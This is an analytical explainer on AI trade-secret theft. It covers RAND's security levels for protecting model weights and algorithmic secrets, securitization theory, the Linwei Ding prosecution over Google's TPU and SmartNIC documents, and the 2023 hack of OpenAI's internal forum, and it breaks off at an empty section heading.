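# AI trade-secret theft cases and the push for government-grade security at AI labs

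## What counts as AI espionage, and what does it mean to securitize a lab?

AI trade-secret theft is the unauthorized taking of confidential information that companies use to build and run AI systems. Two incidents dominate the American debate about it. In March 2024 a federal grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, for copying confidential files about the company's AI hardware. In July 2024 the public learned of a 2023 breach at OpenAI. Advocates, executives and officials have used both incidents to argue that AI companies cannot keep their secrets from foreign states, and that governments should therefore do more to guard them. In August 2026 a federal judge threw out Ding's convictions for economic espionage but upheld those for theft of trade secrets, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

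People use "espionage" loosely for several kinds of theft. An engineer who takes files to a new employer, a criminal who breaks into a company's network and a foreign intelligence officer may all want the same document, but they commit different crimes, and stopping them takes different defenses.

### What a frontier lab has to steal

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. Its most valuable secrets are its model weights, algorithms, and chip and data center designs.

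Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US policy research organization RAND, focuses on weights because they condense all the data, methods and computing power that went into training. The computing power alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the cost of training but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated at the time would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

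The size of a frontier model's weights helps protect them from theft. They fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, and a lab can keep the file on a few guarded servers and cap how fast data leaves them. A competitor can avoid stealing the file by using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another model, often obtained through its public service. RAND counts distillation among 38 ways of attacking a model, although it gives the attacker an imitation rather than the original weights.

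Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better or cheaper models, and they take up little space. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's later study of the problem, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find them scattered across code, documents, messages and the memories of staff. A large training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many to memorize, but a tuning trick may fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

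A thief needs computing power, data and engineers to turn a stolen method into a model, and a rival may independently discover the same method within weeks. But a capable lab can keep using a method after any single set of weights is obsolete. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. A lab that had stolen it before publication would have gained no working model, but it could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. The gains from methods of all kinds add up quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

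Chip and data-center designs describe the machines on which labs train and run models. The more than 2,000 pages that Ding took covered Google's own AI chips and the network cards that connect its machines, according to San Francisco News' *Former Google Engineer Linwei Ding Found Guilty Of Stolen AI Technology* (2026). Such documents are far smaller than model weights, and an employee can upload them in minutes, but they are too long and detailed to memorize. They are the hardest of the three to exploit, since the thief must find people to build the hardware and a factory to make the chips. Neither RAND study covers these designs, since the 2024 study deals only with weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude computing hardware from their definition of an algorithmic insight. RAND's scale of protection, which almost everyone in this debate uses, therefore applies to the Google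 case only by analogy.

### Theft and economic espionage in US law

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. In 1996, Congress created two federal trade-secret crimes, economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) and theft of trade secrets (§ 1832). The two statutes forbid nearly the same acts but differ in what prosecutors must prove about the defendant's purpose.

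| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Stealing, copying or sending a trade secret without authorization, or knowingly receiving a stolen one; attempt and conspiracy also count | The same |
| Beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any |
| State of mind | Intent to turn the secret to that economic benefit, and intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer injury | Intent or knowledge that the offense will benefit the foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
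| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | None |
| Maximum for an individual | 10 years in prison and a fine | 15 years in prison and a fine of $5 million |

In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals circuit that includes California, the model jury instruction *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* defines a "foreign instrumentality" as a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. A private start-up does not qualify merely because it is based in Beijing.

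The law is less settled on how closely the foreign government must be involved. According to the comment on the same instruction, judges should use it where there is evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated. *18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, an archived page of the Justice Department's manual for federal prosecutors, likewise treats foreign government activity as a requirement of § 1831. Judge Vince Chhabria, who presides over the Ding case, read the statute more broadly in April 2025. He held that no government need have sponsored the theft and that the defendant need not have handed anything over, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical as well as economic, but it had to go to the Chinese government, not just to China as a country.

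A hypothetical case shows the difference between theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Maria, who works at a lab in California, copies 300 pages about a cheaper training method to a private drive because a privately owned start-up abroad has promised her shares. This is theft of trade secrets, because she means to profit and knows that her employer will lose an advantage. It is not economic espionage, because no foreign government owns or controls the start-up and she neither intends nor expects to help one. If she had instead promised the pages to a laboratory run by a foreign ministry of defense, still hoping to profit, she would have committed both crimes. If she gave them to the ministry out of conviction and did not intend anyone to gain economically, prosecutors could charge her with economic espionage but not theft of trade secrets.

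Timing can complicate Maria's case further. Suppose she copies the pages for the start-up and applies for a foreign government grant eight months later. The application may show what she wanted when she applied, but the crime depends on what she intended or knew when she committed the charged act. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, similarly conclude from the August ruling that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof that a theft was meant to benefit a foreign government.

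Convictions are a poor measure of how much espionage, in the everyday sense, takes place. A court can acquit a thief of espionage even if a foreign state ends up with the secret, and a successful intelligence operation may never reach court. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but it is a good reason not to judge the threat by the small number of court cases.

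### RAND's five security levels

On the evening itself, Maria's abilities matter to the lab's security team far more than her motives, because the pages leave the building the same way whatever her reasons. RAND based its scale on attackers' capabilities. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill, money, time and access, and matched each class with a security level (SL) that should stop it. The figures below describe one operation by an attacker at the top of each class.

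| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access |
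| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

SL3, the middle of the scale, is the first level with specific defenses against insiders, people who misuse access that the company gave them. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a lab at SL2. A lab at SL3 restricts who can reach the weights, makes those people work through software that hinders copying, and runs a program to spot employees who behave suspiciously, all of which a company can do on its own.

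RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, the top level of the scale, was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 benchmark includes storage with no connection to outside networks, eight independent layers of security (compared with two at SL3) and protection equal to what the US government requires for Top Secret material. The technical argument for a state role in lab security rests mainly on this level.

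It is also the part on which RAND's experts agreed least. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND presents its benchmarks as a starting point for security teams, not as a compliance standard. Labs do not publish which level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs had just about finished SL2 and were moving into SL3.

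Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale to algorithmic secrets, with five parallel levels that add to the protections for weights. A lab can choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithmic secrets. Because employees carry these secrets in their heads, the upper levels restrict people more than machines. Level 4 includes strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and review of employees' social media. Level 5 includes security clearances, a ban on remote work, and on-site living quarters.

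### When a company's secret becomes a matter of national survival

Few companies would impose such conditions to protect a product. Securitization, a concept from international relations, helps explain how they could become acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argued that people turn an ordinary political question into a security question by speaking about it in a particular way. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, in which a political community comes to treat something as "an existential threat to a valued referent object" and so becomes open to urgent and exceptional measures.

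The "referent object" is whatever the speaker says is in danger. The speaker, or securitizing actor, is usually a member of the political elite. For AI labs, it might be a senator, an intelligence official, a chief executive or a well-known researcher, and the threat they name is most often the Chinese state. The audience is whoever must accept the claim before exceptional measures can be taken, such as Congress and the White House for a new law, or a lab's own staff for a regime of clearances. Until the audience accepts the claim, a speech or essay is only an attempt at securitization. E-International Relations' *Security as a Normative Issue* cites work by the political scientist Mark Salter on how audiences can reject the threat or dispute the proposed response, and it faults the 1998 book for leaving the audience too passive.

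When a lab cuts the number of employees who can read its weights because a competitor might undercut its prices, it is managing a business risk. Its board decides, its shareholders pay, and the ordinary rules of employment and publication still apply. Securitization begins when someone argues that losing those weights would endanger the nation, and that the government should therefore vet the staff, close the laboratory to foreigners or forbid the publication of research. The same equipment, such as a badge reader at the laboratory door, can serve either purpose, so the reasons people give for a measure and the normal rules they are willing to set aside for it are better evidence of securitization than the hardware.

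RAND's 2024 study is close to this line. It cites national security as well as intellectual property as a reason to protect weights, which widens the referent object from the company to include the country. But it recommends measures for the labs themselves to adopt and leaves government action outside its scope.

The threat behind a securitized issue may be real. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes Wæver's view that "securityness" is a quality of how people handle threats, not of the threats themselves. A senator who warns that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal a lab's weights may be right. Securitization theory does not supply the evidence needed to judge whether the danger is real or whether exceptional measures are the right response.

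### Tracing a measure back to a case

Speakers who want a larger state role often point to Ding or to the OpenAI breach. That shows that the cases are useful in argument, which is weaker than showing that they changed what labs or governments did. Three questions help to separate the two:

- Did the measure come after the case?
- Do the authors of the measure cite the case?
- Would the measure have stopped the case?

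Dates can disprove a claim that a theft or breach prompted a security measure, but they can't prove it. RAND published an interim version of its weight-security study in 2023, before the Ding indictment and before the OpenAI breach became public, so public news of these events can't have prompted the study. Even when a measure came later, work on it may already have begun before the event.

Citation is more direct evidence, but officials sometimes add a famous case to a bill they drafted for other reasons, and a company's lawyers may advise it not to mention a breach at all. A preamble that names a case is weaker evidence than a record of someone changing their mind because of it.

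RAND's attacker classes help in judging fit, meaning whether the measure would have stopped the case. If the thief was an employee with legitimate access, the relevant defenses start at SL3. Defenses against foreign hackers would have done little, and a ban on removable drives would not have stopped an upload to a private cloud account. A measure with a poor fit may well have been adopted because of the case, since frightened institutions often adopt measures that miss the original problem. But the poor fit weakens the case as a justification, so the measure's supporters need other evidence that it is necessary.

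## What did Linwei Ding take from Google, and what did the courts find?

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential design documents. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he copied more than 1,200 documents to a personal account while looking first for a job and then for investors in China. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria later threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence that Ding wanted to do business with the Chinese state dated from months after the copying.

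### From a job search to a stage in Beijing

Ding moved from China to California in 2010, earned a master's degree and worked for two chip-design companies before he joined Google. He began writing to a recruiter in China in August 2020, according to The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), the fullest account of his trial. Between 2021 and early 2022, the recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little success. One wanted more experience with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI companies use to train their models. Another worried that an engineer used to Google's in-house systems might not adapt elsewhere.

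In April 2022 the recruiter introduced Ding to the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology (Rongshu), a start-up with money from the payments company Ant Group, and the two men spoke in May. On May 21 Ding uploaded 129 files from his work laptop to a personal Google account. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents, 55 of which the government later called trade secrets. In June Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, plus a bonus and stock, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He accepted but kept his job at Google.

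That August the chairman sent him a screenshot that mentioned Google's internal document library and asked him to tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding preferred to wait until he was in China. He wrote that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not after they left the job. The Wire China reported the exchange from messages the court had translated. The exchange is the clearest published evidence that anyone in China asked Ding for what he knew about Google, and the request came from a private company.

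Ding spent the five months from late October 2022 in China. OpenAI released ChatGPT soon after he arrived, and Rongshu, which had been working on data privacy, changed its plans. By February 2023, he and the chairman were discussing a plan to buy a large number of AI chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. In March, they hired consultants to help raise $5 million to $8 million, and the chairman named the project Zhisuan ("smart computing"). Three venture capital firms heard the pitch in April, and none invested. One replied that the presentation left out too many technical points. Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April and made the last of this series of uploads on May 2.

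He then used the Zhisuan name for his own company. On May 30 he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese program that invests $300,000 in each start-up it admits in return for seven percent of the shares. Prosecutors alleged that he listed as a reference a Google vice president he had never met, with an email address Ding had set up. When MiraclePlus emailed that address to request a phone call, Ding downloaded a program for disguising his voice. Nobody has established whether the call took place. MiraclePlus admitted him at the end of August, and he incorporated Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in October.

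Ding's dealings with state bodies first appear in the record that autumn. In early November he reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was willing to invest 10 million yuan under certain conditions. The next day he met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan also signed an agreement with an institute at a university in Sichuan to apply jointly for national and provincial research projects. On November 24 he presented the company to investors in Beijing and described himself as one of fewer than ten people in the world able to build a computing platform of tens of thousands of chips. His list of prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government ministry's think tank. In a document he circulated five days later, Zhisuan cited its experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate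 and upgrade it."

Around the beginning of December, Ding applied to a talent program run by a district of Shanghai. Such programs offer researchers abroad a salary, funds or laboratory space in return for bringing their knowledge to China. Ding wrote that he would help China develop world-class computing infrastructure.

### What Google caught and what it missed

Google first noticed a much smaller upload of 66 files, which Ding made from his work computer to a second personal account on December 2, 2023, while in China. Some of the files contained information about Google staff, so the security team suspected that he was about to leave and take colleagues with him. On December 8 a senior investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video at 9 a.m. California time (1 a.m. in China). Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding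 said that he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed an affidavit stating that he had destroyed every copy of Google's information in his possession, and Fuller closed the case.

The affidavit was false because more than 1,000 confidential files were still in Ding's first personal account. He downloaded the trade secrets from that account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On December 14 he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, and on December 26 he resigned.

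Around December 29, someone outside Google, who has not been publicly identified, told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google suspended Ding's access within about an hour, and its investigators found the previous year's uploads in his network history. The next morning Ding entered the campus on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted the exported files from his laptop before Google locked it. Google referred the case to the FBI on January 5, 2024. Agents broke down his door the following morning, the day before his flight, and seized his devices.

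Google detected the theft of 66 files in December but missed the main series of uploads for a year and a half. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, which is true only of the December files. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that Ding had copied the material in a way that removed the identifying details its monitoring software looked for. The software that tracks uploads and downloads on company devices also records six million events a day, which made the search harder.

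By December 8, Google had a named suspect and a log of what he had uploaded, so volume does not explain why Fuller took the suspect's word instead of checking how far back the copying went. Once the tip arrived, Google found the rest very quickly. Poor investigation was therefore part of the failure, and a company can fix that without new technology.

A second safeguard also failed. Google's systems were meant to raise an alarm when an employee logged in from one place while someone scanned the employee's badge in another. Ding had left his badge with an intern, who scanned it at a Google building on December 4, 6 and 8 while Ding was in China. According to The Wire China, the company failed to flag the mismatch. The intern told the court that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring them to return to the office. In the indictment, the Justice Department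 had listed this alarm among the reasonable measures that made Google's information a trade secret. The law does not require those measures to work every time, so the failure did not weaken the prosecution's case. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called the work of Google's insider-threat team "horrific."

### Which figure counts what

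News reports give at least half a dozen figures for what Ding took. Most of them are correct but count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files that Ding uploaded between May 2022 and May 2023 | First indictment, March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | The same series of uploads | Second indictment, February 2025 |
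| 1,255 documents | The same series of uploads | The government's count at trial |
| About 14,000 pages | The length of the 1,255 documents | The government's estimate at trial |
| 105 documents | The part of the 1,255 that the government said contained trade secrets, in seven categories | Trial |
| 2,425 pages, or "more than 2,000" | The pages that the government said contained trade secrets | Trial |
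| 66 files | A separate upload to a second account in December 2023 | Google's first inquiry |

The alleged secrets therefore made up about 8 percent of the documents and 17 percent of the pages. The two counts are easy to confuse. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), for instance, understates the trade secrets as 105 pages out of 14,000, when there were 105 documents. Citing 14,000 pages of stolen trade secrets overstates the amount, since the government never claimed that most of the pages contained any.

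### What was in the files

All seven categories describe the machines on which Google trains and runs AI, and the software that operates them. Three concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip that Google designs for AI. They cover the inner workings of the chip's four main components, the design and performance of the chips and the machines built from them, and the software that distributes work among them. Two more concern Google's GPU systems. Google buys the GPUs from another company, so these secrets concern the machines and software that it builds around them.

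The last two categories cover a chip component that Google designed for the SmartNIC and the software for that card. The SmartNIC is a network card that moves data between machines at high speed, so each server's main processor doesn't have to. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split its training among thousands of chips. The chips need fast connections because they constantly exchange results, and they need software to make them work as a single computer. Ding worked on this problem at Google and promised to solve it for customers in China.

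The alleged secrets did not include model weights, training data, or the methods Google's researchers use to make a model more capable. According to the indictment, Ding was also authorized to see confidential information about the AI models that ran on these systems, but prosecutors did not charge him with stealing any of it. Someone who read all 105 documents could not have run Google's Gemini, but would have learned a good deal about the kind of computer Google trained it on.

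### The charges and the trial

Ding was arrested in Newark, California, in March 2024 on four counts of theft of trade secrets (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). In February 2025 a grand jury replaced these with fourteen counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets. All fourteen cover dates between June 2022 and April 17, 2023, and none mentions the December 2023 downloads.

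Ding asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts on the ground that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. The judge indicated at an April 2025 hearing that he would probably refuse, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, and Law360 reported his refusal on June 11. He rejected Ding's reading of the statute and found the charges sufficient because an internal memo showed Zhisuan marketing its services to public universities and city governments. But he was unconvinced by prosecutors' other theories, which relied on Ding's knowledge of China's AI policies and his wish to advance them. The idea that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government rather than himself "seems dubious," the judge wrote, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors thus had seven months' notice of the weakness that later undid the espionage counts.

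The trial opened in January 2026. Prosecutors argued that Ding's crime was to build a business on technology that belonged to someone else and then offer it to organizations under government control. They told the jury that leaving Google to start a company in China, or wanting China to succeed, was not a crime. His lawyers described an employee who was preparing to leave, like many Silicon Valley founders, and had taken notes to remember his own work. They accused Google and the government of treating violations of company rules as crimes. The jury did not hear about Ding's FBI interview on the morning of the search, in which he claimed to have taken the notes only for his career. A judge excluded it because the agents had not read him his rights.

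Much of the argument was about whether the documents were secret at all. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), the defense argued in closing that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that some of the information was already public in patents. Prosecutors had claimed in the indictment that only employees who needed the secrets for their work had access to them.

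The two sides also disagreed about how useful the documents would be. The government's experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars to develop. Steve Novak, an expert for the defense, thought it very implausible that anyone could use the documents to replicate the machine or even parts of it.

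Both experts could be right. An engineer may save years by learning which designs worked and still be unable to build the machine without the chips, a factory and hundreds of colleagues. The legal test is whether the information has value because it is secret, not whether a thief could use it to rebuild the product. On January 29, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts. The verdict was unanimous, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). It established that Ding stole trade secrets in each of the seven categories, but not how much the documents would have helped a Chinese competitor.

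### Did anyone in China receive the files?

Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said of the alleged secrets, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone, or even that he had opened them after uploading them. Prosecutor Molly Priedeman instead pointed to the timing, arguing to the jury that Ding uploaded more documents when investors in China asked for more technical detail. This suggests that he used the files to prepare his answers, but not that he gave any of them to anyone.

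The nearest thing to a disclosure is a video that Ding uploaded from his work computer in August 2023. MiraclePlus had asked applicants for a product demonstration, and Ding made the recording viewable by anyone with the link. According to activity logs, a MiraclePlus executive viewed it three days later. Prosecutors said the video showed Ding explaining technology built by Google, not Zhisuan. If they were right, some information about Google's systems reached a Chinese investor, though not through the 105 documents.

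Investigators could see when an outsider opened something in Ding's personal account, as they did with the video, but they produced no such record for the files. That makes it less likely that he shared them the same way, though he could have shown someone his screen or repeated what he had read. The recruiter's other clients had wanted his experience, and Rongshu's chairman wanted him to brief the software team, neither of which required sending anyone a file.

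The Next Web wrote after the acquittal that "the material is still gone." If this means that a competitor has the documents, the published evidence does not support it. The FBI seized Ding's devices and obtained a warrant for both of his accounts within six weeks of his first interview with Google. No one has shown that another copy exists, though the possibility can't be ruled out.

### Why the judge threw out the espionage convictions

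Three weeks after the trial, Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to acquit him on every count or order a new trial. On June 12, Chhabria rejected a complaint that prosecutors had removed potential jurors because of their Chinese descent, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026). A judge can set aside a guilty verdict if no rational jury could have found the charge proved beyond a reasonable doubt. On June 29, Chhabria upheld the seven theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The judge postponed his decision on the espionage counts.

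On those counts, the jury had to decide what Ding intended or knew at the time of the thefts in the indictment, which were complete by April 2023. Nearly everything that connected him to the state came later, between September and December, including the talks with the state-owned investor, the agreement with the university, the list of prospective customers and the application to the talent program. The Justice Department also cited evidence that he intended to help two government-controlled entities develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. All of this might show his intent in November without establishing what it was at the time of the thefts.

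At a hearing in May, prosecutor Casey Boome argued that a rational juror could infer Ding's earlier intent from what he did months later, and that it would be "remarkable" to hold otherwise. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* quotes the judge's reply that this was "too great a leap." At a second hearing in June, Boome claimed that the jury could have dated Ding's plan to work with state bodies to May 2022, when the uploads began. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the judge called it a "real stretch" to find that intent even in spring 2023.

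Boome is right that people seldom write down their intentions when they commit a crime, and that juries often infer them from what the defendant did next. But if Ding planned from the outset to sell to the state, the evidence reported from the trial contains no sign of it for well over a year. In May 2022 he was talking to a private start-up about a job. Zhisuan did not yet exist, and Rongshu was not yet planning a supercomputer. By the end of July he had taken more than half of the 105 documents. Even in April 2023, when he had the supercomputer plan, he was pitching to venture capital firms.

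The government might have done better to argue that Ding knew his theft would help the Chinese state, whether or not he wanted it to, since anyone who builds AI supercomputers in China could expect public bodies among the customers. But expecting such customers eventually falls well short of knowing, when he copied the files, that the theft would benefit them. Chhabria had also warned in 2025 that a benefit to China as a country was not enough.

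Prosecutors also argued that Ding committed theft when he downloaded the secrets from his personal account to his own computer in December 2023. He was plainly courting state customers at the time, so if the download was a theft, it would coincide with the alleged intent. At the May hearing, prosecutor Roland Chang described the uploads and the downloads as two instances of the same crime. In June, his colleague Priedeman called them different means of committing one crime, as part of a continuing course of conduct.

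Chhabria doubted that a person could steal the same documents twice. He reasoned that each upload could be a separate theft because it took new information from Google, whereas the download only moved files that Ding had already stolen. He also told prosecutors that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft of trade secrets. The indictment supports this, since every count ends in April 2023, before the download. Fondo said the government could have fixed the problem at trial by arguing, in a few sentences, that Ding intended to benefit China when he downloaded the files. The government didn't make that argument, and a judge cannot uphold a conviction on a theory that the jury never considered.

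The judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage on August 20. He found too little evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding had meant to help the Chinese government or known that he would (order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). He found the later evidence only slightly more persuasive. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. By the autumn of 2023, Ding had developed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government."

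This last finding makes it harder to treat the acquittal as a technicality. Better dates in the indictment would have removed the gap between the theft and the intent, and a jury might then have reached a conviction on the December downloads that the judge would have upheld. But prosecutors would still have had to show that selling a service to state customers amounts to benefiting the state through the theft. Chhabria let that theory go to trial in 2025. His 2026 description of Ding's motives suggests that he found the evidence for it weak, although he did not need to decide the case on that ground.

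### The sentence and the appeals

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). The defense wanted three months of home confinement and no restitution. Much of the gap came from a dispute over money, because federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the loss the thief caused or intended. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that the government could not prove he intended any. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that the lawyers relied on the judge's own finding that Ding had never built a product from the documents and seemed incapable of getting his company off the ground.

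The guideline range was zero to six months, as the defense had argued. On September 1 Chhabria exceeded it, sentencing Ding to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. He considered the range too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property," and he rejected home confinement because it would not deter others. Less than two weeks earlier, in his ruling acquitting Ding of espionage, he had used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," which *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) applies to the theft. The two descriptions are consistent if Ding copied the files methodically but had no organized plan for using them.

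Ding must also pay Google more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine: NDTV Profit, relying on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, gives $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's October 19 article *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal his acquittal on the espionage counts, and a higher court could restore the jury's verdict on them. They had not announced an appeal when the ruling came out in August, and press coverage up to mid-October mentions none.

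## What happened in the 2023 breach at OpenAI?

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times first reported the breach on July 4, 2024, in an article that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Unlike the Ding case, the breach has no trial record, and nearly everything known about it comes from two unnamed people who spoke to the Times and a few sentences from OpenAI's spokespeople.

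### What the hacker reached

According to the two sources, the hacker never got into the systems where OpenAI keeps and builds its AI, so nothing suggests that any model weights left the company. The forum posts were closer to algorithmic secrets, which RAND's researchers found scattered through staff messages at a lab.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how valuable the posts were. The company released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its architecture, so a frank technical discussion from those months could have saved a rival a lot of work. But the published accounts do not specify which projects the posts covered, how many the hacker read, or how long the hacker had access.

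Public accounts do not explain how the hacker got in. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had "identified and fixed the underlying issue." That issue could have been a stolen password, a software flaw or an employee the hacker tricked. Each calls for a different defense, so any claim that a particular security measure would have prevented the breach is a guess.

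### Why OpenAI kept quiet

OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. The Times's sources said the executives did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no danger to national security, since they believed the hacker was a private individual with "no known ties" to any foreign state.

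The first reason roughly matches the law at the time, which, based on the public facts, doesn't seem to have required OpenAI to disclose the breach. California's breach-notification statute covers personal information, not a company's technical secrets, so it would have applied only if the hacker had also taken certain personal data, such as Social Security numbers or account passwords. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule in July 2023 requiring publicly traded companies to disclose serious cyber incidents, but OpenAI was privately held and the rule came months after the breach. A 2022 federal law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure still lacked the regulations needed to put it into effect. Hacking victims also generally don't have to call the police.

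The belief about the hacker is harder to assess because OpenAI has not explained it publicly. A company can search its own logs for the account an intruder used, the internet addresses they connected from and the pages they opened. It can also hire a security firm to compare the intruder's methods with those of known groups. But an internet address identifies only the last computer in a chain, which the intruder may have rented or hacked, and an intelligence service can hire a freelancer or imitate one. The FBI can obtain warrants for records held by internet and email providers, ask foreign police for help and compare the results with what intelligence agencies know.

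OpenAI may still have had good evidence. Perhaps the hacker wrote to the company to boast or to ask for money. But an outsider who doesn't know what the evidence was can conclude from "no known ties" only that OpenAI had not found any ties.

Even if the executives were right that the hacker was a private individual, that was a weak reason not to call the FBI. Breaking into a company's computers and stealing trade secrets are federal crimes whether or not a foreign state is involved, and a private thief can sell what he takes to a government. Google went to the FBI about a week after it learned of Ding's presentation in Beijing, though it had a named suspect who was about to leave the country. By not calling the FBI, OpenAI gave up its best chance to find out whether the executives were right.

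The executives asked the questions companies usually ask after a breach, such as whether customers were affected. Some employees feared that an adversary such as China could steal technology that might one day endanger national security, and they wondered how seriously OpenAI took the problem.

### Did the breach prompt Aschenbrenner's memo?

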